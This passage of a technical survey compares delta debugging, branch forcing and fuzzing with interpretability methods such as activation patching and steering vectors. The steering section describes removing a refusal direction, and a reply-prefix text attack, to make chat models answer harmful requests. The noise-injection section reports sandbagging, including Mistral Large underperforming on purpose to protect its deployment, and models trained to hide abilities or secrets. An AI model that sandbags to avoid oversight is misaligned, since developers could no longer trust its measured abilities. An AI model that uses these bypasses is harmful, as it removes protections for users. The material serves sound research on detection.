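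An activation can pass only one of the tests for sufficiency and necessity. For example, the specimen program returns 0 only if all four letters of MAGI are right. Consider a run on MAGI and a run on ROSE, each followed by four zero bytes. Copying any one letter of MAGI into the ROSE run just changes the sum, so no letter is sufficient to produce 0. Every letter is necessary, though, because replacing any one of them in the MAGI run with its counterpart from ROSE makes the program return a sum instead of 0. Delta debugging on this pair would end with a single letter, having already put the other three into the passing run. Zeller warns that a cause reported this way may be only a contributing factor, and that the programmer has to work out how it interacts with everything the two runs have in common.

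The results reverse if either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Denoising finds both, while noising only one has no effect because the other still works. A patch without an effect is therefore weak evidence that the patched component is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. The information might equally have been in the patched activation, with no effect because another component was also needed or held a duplicate.

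Language models contain such duplicates. In GPT-2 small, for example, when researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads that normally do little take over part of the job, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving a measured effect of about 30% of the original contribution. They think this is usually still large enough to notice, but ranking components by measured effect will place those with good backups too low.

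*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a component's patching score includes interactions with other components, so it depends partly on their state. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and the copied activation, which is a good reason to choose two prompts that differ as little as possible.

### Following a path, and estimating with gradients

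An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. If patching head A changes the answer, A may have contributed to the answer directly or through a later head B. In path patching, the researcher lets the change reach only one chosen component and keeps all other connections as they were.

A simple version isolates a component's direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes doing this at the end of the corrupted run, by subtracting the component's output from the final vector and adding its output from the clean run. Later layers have already finished, so the change doesn't affect them. Subtracting this direct effect from the effect of an ordinary patch gives the indirect effect, which passes through later layers.

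There are far more connections than components, so testing them one by one is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search. It starts at the output, tests which incoming connections matter, and then repeats the process for the components those connections come from. The result is a circuit, a set of components and connections that together perform a task. This method works backwards from the symptom, like Yona's hunt for the serial-number check, whereas delta debugging takes all the differences at one moment in the run and searches them together.

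Attribution patching saves more time by estimating the effects of patches without making them. Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, when a component has activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make. Then

$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$

where the gradient ∇ₐM gives the rate at which M changes as each number in a changes. A single backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradients for all components. Delta debugging has no equivalent, because there is no way to change a pointer slightly and see whether the compiler gets slightly closer to crashing.

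The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, which it isn't. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with exact patching on 14 combinations of models and tasks. For the five components that mattered most, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. The errors arose mainly in the layers after the patched component, so that component's own behavior did not help predict them.

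Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the approximation, ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the error from 20% to 8% on a task about names, but only from 53% to 51% on factual recall. Gradients are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of components to check with exact patching, but the shortlist may miss important ones, especially when the question is where a model stores facts.

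### What the comparison run decides

Zeller's method can identify a variable as a cause only if its value differs between the two runs. Activation patching has the same limitation, which researchers use to choose what they test. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples based on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian version locates where the model represents the language. Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre locates where the model processes the landmark. Adding "the city of" to one prompt and "the country of" to the other locates where the model decides which fact to retrieve. These patches give no information about parts of the model that treat both prompts alike. The two runs can also use different models. *Weight Patching* (2026) keeps the input the same and copies activations from a specialised model into the model it was based on.

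Two reasonable ways of corrupting the same prompt can lead to different conclusions. Zhang and Nanda tried replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and also a popular alternative, which keeps the words but adds random noise to the vectors that represent them. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they restored five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than with replaced words. Someone who used only noise would conclude that recall happens in a few particular layers, but the results from replacing words show little sign of that. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave the sharper peak.

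The methods also gave different results for which attention heads matter when a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", and certain heads find that name and copy it. Normally these heads direct 58% of their attention to Mary. With noise, they direct 26% to Mary and 21% to John, a split that does not occur when the names are swapped. Restoring the heads that guide the copying repaired the answer fully after a name swap but only about halfway after noise. So the noise probably disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise where possible. The choice of words to replace also matters, since replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main copying heads, while changing the first two names revealed nearly all of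 them.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two control experiments. One copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words, to check whether the effect depends on the specific words. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads, to check whether any similar disturbance would have had the same effect.

### Testing an explanation

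Researchers can also use causal abstraction to test what an activation represents. They write a simple algorithm that the network might be using and match one of its variables to part of the network's activations. They then run the algorithm and the network on the same two inputs, and in each they copy the matched value from one run into the other. If the match is right, the algorithm and the network should give the same answer each time.

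*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses an addition algorithm as an example. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If a researcher copies the "carry" variable from the second sum into the first, the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42. A network that adds in the same way should also answer 32 when the researcher copies the matching part of its activations.

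That part can be a set of directions in the activations instead of a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains these directions so that copying along them gives the predicted answers as often as possible. For the carry variable, DAS reached 65% agreement at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in the smaller Gemma-2 2B. Agreement was much higher on multiple-choice questions, at 94% to 99% on the answer itself. Llama may therefore use something like carrying, but the school method clearly doesn't fully describe how it adds.

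The other half of MIB tests circuits. The evaluators keep the activations inside a proposed circuit, replace the rest with activations from a different input, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. They repeat this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and the score is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. A score of 0 is perfect, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7.

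Exact patching did not always find the best circuits. On the names task in GPT-2 small, it came first with a score of 0.02 (lower is better). On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, while attribution patching scored 0.15 and a version of it that averages gradients at several points between the two runs scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow, which may explain part of the difference. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, so it can miss what happens when many change together. It was too slow to run on the larger models.

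Later entrants improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects helped. Nonlinear mappings did substantially better at matching variables, but their results need some caution. Sutter and colleagues, cited by Liu and Chen, showed that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. With such a mapping, high agreement reflects the mapping more than the network.

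### Mixtures that no input produces

Copying values from one real run into another can create a mixture of values that has never occurred in any run. GCC detected such a mixture and aborted. Zeller regards the rest of the program as a filter because an inconsistent state usually causes an error that appeared in neither original run, so the algorithm can discard the test.

A language model has no such filter and computes probabilities for the next token from whatever activations it receives. Replacing many activations at once can have unexpected effects. In models that process speech, *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that copying one activation at the answer position shifted the output in the expected direction, but copying the activations at all positions sometimes shifted it the opposite way.

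A patch that damages the model can also appear to restore its behaviour. Suppose again that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both cities the same logit, the difference is 0 and the formula gives R = 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's logit or probability separately. *Test, then Route* (2026) adds a rule, much like Zeller's "unresolved" category, that a changed answer counts only if the two possible answers together still have a probability of at least 30%.

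Less obvious mixtures are also common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all normal activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius r, the horizontal position of the rightmost point and the vertical position of the topmost point are each normal, but combining them gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. They also found unusual activations in practice with three popular methods, including DAS. These activations are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if that part activates a pathway the model never uses on real inputs and the model still produces the expected answer.

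A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is 1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but later layers don't use it. The second number is 0 for both prompts, although changing it would change the output. A researcher copies only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1, even though it was 0 in both original runs. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the information that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of subspace illusion in 2023, and Wu and colleagues replied by disputing how often it occurs in practice.

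Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested both sides of that dispute. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then trained DAS to switch a model's answer between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathway rather than the model's own mechanism. Checking for activations unusually far from normal did not expose these false successes, because their activations were often closer to normal than those of the real successes.

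Their test of the later layers worked better. It reruns the patched model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test, which supports Wu and colleagues, at least for simple grammar and name tasks. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from using the most obvious directions. The test caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

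### When much of the state matters

Zeller expected delta debugging to struggle with programs in which a large part of the state decides the outcome, and named numerical and cryptographic programs as typical examples. With such programs, it may take many tests to find out that a large difference can't be narrowed further. Neural networks are numerical programs, so delta debugging ought to struggle with them too.

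Activation patching avoids this problem partly because its results are less specific. Delta debugging reduced 1,224 differences to one pointer, whereas patching usually narrows the search only to a layer or a head, whose output is a vector of many numbers. Also, a crash either happens or doesn't, whereas patching measures effects on a continuous scale and can therefore detect a component that contributes only a tenth of the total effect.

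Structure also helps make this kind of copying possible. Zeller was surprised at how often a program carries on after its variables are altered, and suggests that in a well-organised program only a few variables are responsible for any one behaviour. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) similarly argues that patching can work in networks only if activations have a systematic structure, so that a replacement changes one thing without ruining the rest. To test this on simple sentences, the researchers built activations from separate parts for each word and its role, such as the subject or the object. Patching with these activations gave almost the same results as patching with real ones.

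How far the narrowing goes depends on the task. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, the best methods in MIB scored 0.00 to two decimal places, so circuits with a very small share of the connections reproduced the model's behaviour. On harder school science questions, the best score was 0.18. A method would get that score if, for example, its circuits reproduced none of the behaviour with less than 18% of the connections and all of it with 18% or more. That is much better than random circuits, but far from narrowing the search to a single pointer.

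However well the narrowing works, the analyst first needs a run that shows the behaviour, such as Zeller's run of GCC on a file that crashed it. An analyst who has the specimen but has never seen an input that starts with MAGI has no such run to copy state from.

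## Forcing a run into states that no input produced

An analyst without a second run to copy from can invent a value. Suppose version B of the specimen receives ROSE followed by four zero bytes, for which it normally returns 313. The analyst pauses the program in a debugger just after the comparison, changes the result from false to true, and lets it continue. The program then returns 0, which no input starting with ROSE makes it do on its own. In version A, forcing the first comparison only brings the run to the second, which also fails, so the analyst has to force all four.

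A trace of the specimen would reveal the letters of MAGI even without forcing the check, but many programs transform the input before checking it. Forcing the check in such a program reveals the hidden code, but the analyst still has to find the input another way.

### Reversing one branch to find a bug

Zhang, Gupta and Gupta (2006), in *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching*, used forced branches to debug programs whose correct output is known. Their tool runs the failing input once and records every branch decision. It then reruns the program from the start, reversing a single decision each time, until the output is correct. Reversing branches leaves much less to try than changing the values of variables, because a branch has only two outcomes while an integer variable can hold billions of values.

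One of the test programs, flex, printed a 1 instead of a 0 as the 538th character of its output. Reversing one branch decision corrected the output, although the branch itself was correct. It had gone the wrong way because of an outdated table entry, and tracing that entry backwards led to the mistake, a line that used `base[i+1]` instead of `base[i]`.

The order of the attempts matters. One failing run of the build tool make contained 166,837 branch decisions. When the search worked backwards from the wrong output, it took 155,492 attempts to find a useful one. Starting with decisions that depended on the troublesome part of the input and also influenced the wrong output reduced this to 102 attempts, which took less than half a minute.

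The method found a useful reversal for 15 of 20 bugs. In two of the other five, the program ran the right instructions but one of them calculated a wrong value. The remaining three bugs were too complex for any single reversal to repair.

A reversal can also make a failure disappear without explaining it. The altered run may never reach the instruction where the program crashed. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a crash as fixed only if the program executes that instruction without crashing. They also need a time limit. If a loop should stop when i equals 1000 and the tool reverses that check, i goes on to 1001 and the loop never ends.

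### Running malware without its inputs

Someone analysing malware usually has no correct output to aim for and wants to see as much of the program's behaviour as possible. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that supplies random values when a program reads input, forces a few branches, and lets the others run as usual. In its fastest search mode, the tool forces a branch to its other side if that side has not yet run. Version A of the specimen would need one ordinary run and four forced ones, with each forced run getting one letter further than the run before.

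Larger programs tend to crash when forced, because the run has skipped code that later code relies on. For example, a program may reserve memory for a record only if a certain check succeeds. If the check fails and the analyst forces a later branch that uses the record, the pointer to it still contains 0, which is not a valid address. Peng and colleagues first tried stopping at such errors, but they were too common. Skipping the faulty instructions didn't work either, because the damage spread. X-Force repairs the memory instead:

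1. The program tries to use address 4, which is the empty pointer plus an offset of 4.
2. X-Force reserves a block of memory, say at address 1000.
3. It changes the pointer and any copies of it from 0 to 1000, and changes the 4 to 1004.

For the last step, X-Force has to track which values the program computed from which others by adding or subtracting. This tracking made programs run 473 times slower on average than they did under the same instrumentation software alone.

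In return, X-Force reached much more code. On a version of the compiler GCC, running the inputs from a standard benchmark executed 157,451 distinct instructions, while X-Force executed 227,546, including all of those. It did worse on a Perl interpreter, executing 33,643 instructions compared with 55,964 for the benchmark inputs. Much of the interpreter's behaviour depends on the structure it builds from a valid Perl script, and forcing branches does not produce a valid script.

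The malware sample dg003.exe resembles the specimen. Over about five hours, 800 runs of X-Force revealed behaviours that human analysts had missed in their published report, including one that deletes every file on the disk. A command number from the attackers' server determines which of these behaviours runs. The server was no longer active, and the malware decoded its messages with a private algorithm that Peng and colleagues thought a constraint solver could not handle. They could therefore show what the malware would do on command, but they did not have the messages that would trigger these behaviours.

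*PMP* (You, Zhang and colleagues), a successor to X-Force, avoids most of the tracking by reserving one block of memory in advance and filling it with random addresses within the block. An invalid pointer then usually leads into the block, and the value stored there points to another place in the block. Filling the block with zeros would also prevent crashes, but unrelated pointers would all end up at address 0 and overwrite each other's data. PMP was 84 times faster than X-Force and exposed 98% more malicious behaviours in 400 malware samples.

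### Steering vectors

With a language model, the usual way to force a state is to add a steering vector to its activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, describe the standard recipe. The researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in some property, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, in one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

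$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|} \sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|} \sum_{y \in D_-} h(y)$

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x, and D₊ and D₋ are the two sets. During a new run, the researcher replaces the activation h at every token with

$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda v,$

where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the property. Subtracting a refusal vector makes chat models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Adding a vector for an "evil" persona changed one small model's career advice from setting clear goals to not hesitating to sabotage others.

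This resembles forcing a branch, because the researcher produces the effect of a decision without its normal cause. As with activation patching, the researcher has nothing to repair, but also gets no crash when the state makes no sense.

### Adding random noise

Unlike a steering vector, random noise added to a model's weights or activations does not require the researcher to know what property to look for. Some researchers call adding this noise fuzzing, although ordinary fuzzing varies a program's inputs.

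Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used noise to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Their idea was that random damage should make an honest model worse, but might sometimes break whatever holds a sandbagging model back before it breaks the underlying ability. They added normally distributed noise to the weights, raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five random seeds. The result is the improvement ratio

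$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy with it. Across a range of models and tests, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for normal models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones.

The largest ratios are less impressive than they look. The 10.3 came from a model instructed to get multiple-choice science questions wrong. Its accuracy without noise must have been below 10%, because 10.3 times 10% would exceed 100%. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, so noise could have more than doubled the score just by making the model guess.

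Guessing can't explain the results on open-ended maths problems. In one test, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but was also shown a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and sometimes wrote that it was answering incorrectly to protect its deployment. Two copies with added noise got all 30 right and wrote nothing about the note. Tice and colleagues selected these two from a large sweep, so luck may have helped a little, but noise can't give a model the answers to 10 maths problems it is unable to solve.

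The method did much less well in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a later test by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. In this contest, one team trained models to hide abilities and another team tried to identify them. The sandbagging models were password-locked, so they performed badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers tried noise after the contest, when they already knew which models were which. The average ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not. A model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 54.7% in the first case and 51.9% in the second. Scores often rose even when the prompt contained the password, so a rise did not show that a model was hiding anything.

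Taylor and colleagues had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to underperform. Noise may disrupt prompted underperformance more easily than underperformance trained into the weights. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Tice and colleagues got ratios of about 3 and 5 from two password-locked models. A team trying to defeat detection made Taylor and colleagues' models, and one of the models had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a real weaker model.

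### Behaviour that no input produces

All these methods can produce behaviour that would never occur otherwise. If the specimen had a branch for b[0] > 255, X-Force would run the code behind it just as it runs the code behind the MAGI check, although no byte is that large. Peng and colleagues accept this risk because X-Force reverses very few decisions, about 13 out of 30,000 in an average run of GCC, and most of these are ordinary checks, such as whether a file has opened.

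Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost certainly puts a model in a state that no prompt produces. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. For practically all possible weights, adding a steering vector to one of these points gives a point that matches none of the others. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token will fail to match at the next.

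This proof is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. A steered activation that differed from a natural one by a billionth would count as unreachable, but the model would presumably behave the same with either. The proof also doesn't account for the rounding in real models.

Mishra and colleagues tested how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations in three small models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time, and even the closest token's activations were far from the steered ones. They also tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of harmful answers. With 32 or more examples, these prompts often overcame the model's refusals, yet its activations moved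 further from the steered ones. They conclude that steering and prompting work differently inside the model. That may be right, but the distance alone is weak evidence because a long prompt changes activations for many reasons. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell which departures from normal activations undermine a conclusion.

An analyst can settle the matter for a particular behaviour by finding an ordinary input that produces it. For the specimen, this means running the unaltered program on MAGI and four zero bytes. The sum would be 286, so an output of 0 confirms the hidden branch. For language models, Mishra and colleagues tried a very simple text attack, which makes the model begin its reply with the word "Here". They compared it with steering on 572 harmful requests:

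| Model | Complied normally | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

An attack using only text confirms what steering suggested about the first model. Steering still works on the last model, but this attack never does. Some other prompt might work, so users may still be able to make that model comply, but the steering result doesn't show that they can.

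Choosing the start of a reply is a mild kind of forcing, since the model might never have begun that way. But all the activations still come from text, which avoids the problem with steering. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" was among the most effective ways to help another model guess the secret, ahead of the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. A model without a secret would also complete that sentence, so the completion still needs to be checked.

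### Answers that can be checked

An unreachable state can still be informative if the analyst can check the result independently. Zhang and colleagues know the correct output, so it doesn't matter that no input could produce their altered run. If a model with added noise solves a hard maths problem, the ability was almost certainly in the original weights. The analyst can discard a hundred wrong answers and keep the one that passes the check. The same applies if a model reveals a password, because the analyst can try it.

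Checking the answer shows what a model can do but not what it tends to do. Taylor and colleagues had this problem with both noise and training. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that task, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Restoring an ability is enough for judging how dangerous a model could be, but it doesn't show whether the model was hiding the ability or had never been given the right prompt.

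Statements about intentions are even harder to verify. If a model under heavy noise generates a statement that it plans to deceive its developers, there is no known answer to check it against, and damaged models generate many strange statements. An ordinary prompt that led the undamaged model to act deceptively would be much better evidence, but the statement does little to help find one.

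## Searching for revealing inputs by fuzzing and automated prompting

Fuzzing is one way to find an ordinary input that brings out hidden behaviour. Purely random inputs rarely get past a program's first few checks, so most modern fuzzers use coverage. They record which parts of the code each input reaches and make new inputs by changing the ones that reached new code.

### The fuzzing loop

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) made this approach popular, and its successor AFL++ is still in active development. The maintainers mark AFL++'s *Technical Details* as outdated, but it remains a good explanation of the basic loop:

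1. The analyst supplies a few sample inputs, or seeds, which form the initial queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue and mutates it. At first it works systematically, flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. Later it makes several random changes at once and splices inputs together.
3. AFL runs the program on each mutated input. Extra instructions at the program's branch points count how often the run takes each edge, which is a step from one block of code directly to another.
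4. If the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, AFL adds the input to the queue. It does the same if the count for an edge falls into a new range. The ranges are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more.
5. If the program crashes, AFL saves the input for the analyst.

AFL groups execution counts into ranges, so it keeps an input that makes a block run twice instead of once, but discards one that makes a loop run 48 times instead of 47.

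Recording edges also lets AFL avoid path explosion. If a loop contains one two-way branch and runs 20 times, there are 2^20 paths through it, or about a million, but fewer than ten edges. Most programs that people fuzz have between 2,000 and 10,000 branch points, so a small table is enough to record the edges.

The disadvantage is that AFL largely ignores the order of events. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a program with several plugins that read and change the same variables. Running the plugins in a different order can leave the program in a very different state, even though AFL records the same edges. AFL++ can record each edge together with the few steps before it, which distinguishes more of these cases but gives the fuzzer far more to cover.

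One of AFL's own tests shows how much coverage feedback helps. The target was GNU patch, a program that reads a file describing changes and applies them to another file. Starting from a dummy text file, blind mutation reached 265 edges and produced only the first four bytes of a valid change file. In a comparable number of runs, AFL reached 2,597 edges and produced a change file with four separate parts, without being given the format.

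### Recognising a bug

A fuzzer also needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether something went wrong. The simplest rule is that a program should not crash. But a program that writes past the end of a block of memory may overwrite other data and keep running.

Sanitizers make such errors visible. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program as soon as an instruction accesses one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) credit such tools for the accuracy of their earlier bug reports. They had sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

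### Fuzzing the specimen

Suppose a fuzzer can run the specimen 10,000 times a second. If it picks all eight bytes at random every time, it needs about 4.3 billion runs on average, or about five days, to produce an input that starts with MAGI.

Coverage makes version A much easier. Suppose the seed has none of the four letters in place, each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value, and the fuzzer always mutates the input that has passed the most checks. To produce the M, a mutation must pick the first of eight positions and the right one of 256 values, which happens on average once in 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. The resulting input passes the first check and takes a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it. The other three letters also take an average of 2,048 tries each, so the total is about 8,200 runs, or less than a second.

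A real fuzzer doesn't identify which input has got furthest. If it chooses evenly among the inputs in its queue, finding the four letters requires 2,048 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 20,480 runs on average, which still takes only two seconds.

Version B gives no such partial reward. An input that starts with MAGX takes the same edges as one that starts with ROSE, so the fuzzer discards it. A fuzzer that changes only one byte at a time would never find the word from this seed, because it would need to get all four letters right at once. Changing many bytes at once can work, but takes about as long as blind guessing.

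AFL++ addresses this problem with CmpLog, which records the values that a program compares. When the input starts with ROSE, the log shows that the program compared ROSE with MAGI. The fuzzer then replaces ROSE with MAGI in the input, which solves version B in a few runs. This method fails if the program scrambles the input before comparing it, because the fuzzer can no longer find the compared value in the input. Some fuzzers then use a constraint solver.

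Even when the fuzzer finds MAGI, it doesn't raise an alarm, because returning 0 breaks no rule that a sanitizer checks. It only adds the input to the queue. For version A, the queue would contain five inputs, and the analyst could easily look at them all. For most real programs, AFL's queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs.

### What fuzzing finds and misses

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software for free. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). Kilian and Ingram report in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that the service has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, with almost no false alarms.

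Many projects have large areas of code that no fuzzer reaches. For each area, someone has to write a fuzz target, a short function that passes the generated data to the code under test. In 2023, Google put average coverage at about 30% of a project's code. GitHub describes an extreme case, GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops. It had been fuzzed continuously for seven years when a human researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer had two active fuzzers and 19% coverage, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers.

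Language models can write some of the missing targets. Google (2024) used them to find an OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades and that the human-written targets could not have reached.

A fuzzer can reach full coverage and still miss a bug. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number in the user's request. A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without an error, because the program fails only if the number is 4,312. CmpLog doesn't help, since the function makes no comparison.

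A real flaw of this sort went undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026. FFmpeg divides a frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means "no slice yet". But a frame could have 65,536 slices, one of which would be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat the empty space beside that slice as part of it and write outside the memory it had reserved.

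Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic, but never with a frame that had enough slices to trigger the bug. Counting edges as AFL does would have done little to guide a fuzzer toward such a frame, because AFL groups all counts of 128 or more together, so it treats 200 repetitions the same as 65,536. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, identify a possible weakness, and then run the program to check.

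Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes another old flaw, which an unreleased model found in EDK II, the basis of most server firmware. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that fuzzing projects had targeted the code and security auditors had reviewed it. This case is weaker evidence about the limits of fuzzing than the FFmpeg case, because the fuzzing projects may never have run the faulty lines.

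Some flaws also need more time or data than fuzzers allow. Fuzzers usually stop a run after well under a second, but one flaw in the PDF library Poppler appears only after a counter has gone up about 4.3 billion times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration.

Language models have not made fuzzing redundant. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, while BigSleep uses a language model to review new code and write test cases. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs they reported were the same. The true overlap is probably higher, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60%, but either way each system finds many bugs that the other misses. Groß couldn't compare the cost per bug, so it is unclear which system finds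 more bugs for the same money.

### Coverage in neural networks

Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because the program that runs the network performs nearly the same instructions on every input, so a single test may cover all of them. Researchers tried to measure coverage using activations instead.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. For a set of test inputs T and a set of neurons N, it is

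$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \dfrac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold. In words, it is the share of neurons that at least one test activates strongly.

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually changes an image to make them disagree, while also activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Gradients show which changes help, so the search gets partial rewards that a fuzzer working on version B does not. Disagreement serves as the test oracle, since two networks that label the same image differently can't both be right. In one example, slightly darkening a road scene made a driving network steer towards the guardrail. But the method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

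*TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) is closer to AFL. It mutates inputs at random and keeps one if its activations are far enough from those of every input it has already kept. It also uses oracles that are hard to dispute. One checks whether a calculation produces "not a number", the value computers return for undefined results such as 0/0, and another checks whether a network disagrees with a copy of itself that stores numbers less precisely.

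Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by adding a reward for activating a wider variety of neurons to existing algorithms that produce inputs a network misclassifies. Raising neuron coverage produced tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the network's answers towards a few classes.

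A plausible reason is that neurons and lines of code contribute to failures differently. A mistake in a line of code can't cause a failure until a test runs that line, so low coverage guarantees that something remains untested. A neuron, however, takes part in the calculation on every input, and wrong answers usually come from combinations of activations. Two images that each activate a different half of the neurons give 100% coverage but try only two combinations.

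Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accept much of this criticism in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, but they attribute the problem to counting neurons one by one. They instead measure how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, including how neurons vary together. This measure increased with the diversity of the tests, and using it to guide mutations exposed more varied errors. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed nine measures for language models, based on attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty about its output. They used these to decide which tests to run first and to guide the search for new ones.

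These measures can help a tester avoid repeating the same kind of test, but no score on any of them would show that the network has no faults left to find. Code coverage can't show that for a program either, as the FFmpeg flaw demonstrates, but it at least showed GStreamer's developers that only 19% of their code had been tested, and which parts had not.

### Letting one language model test another

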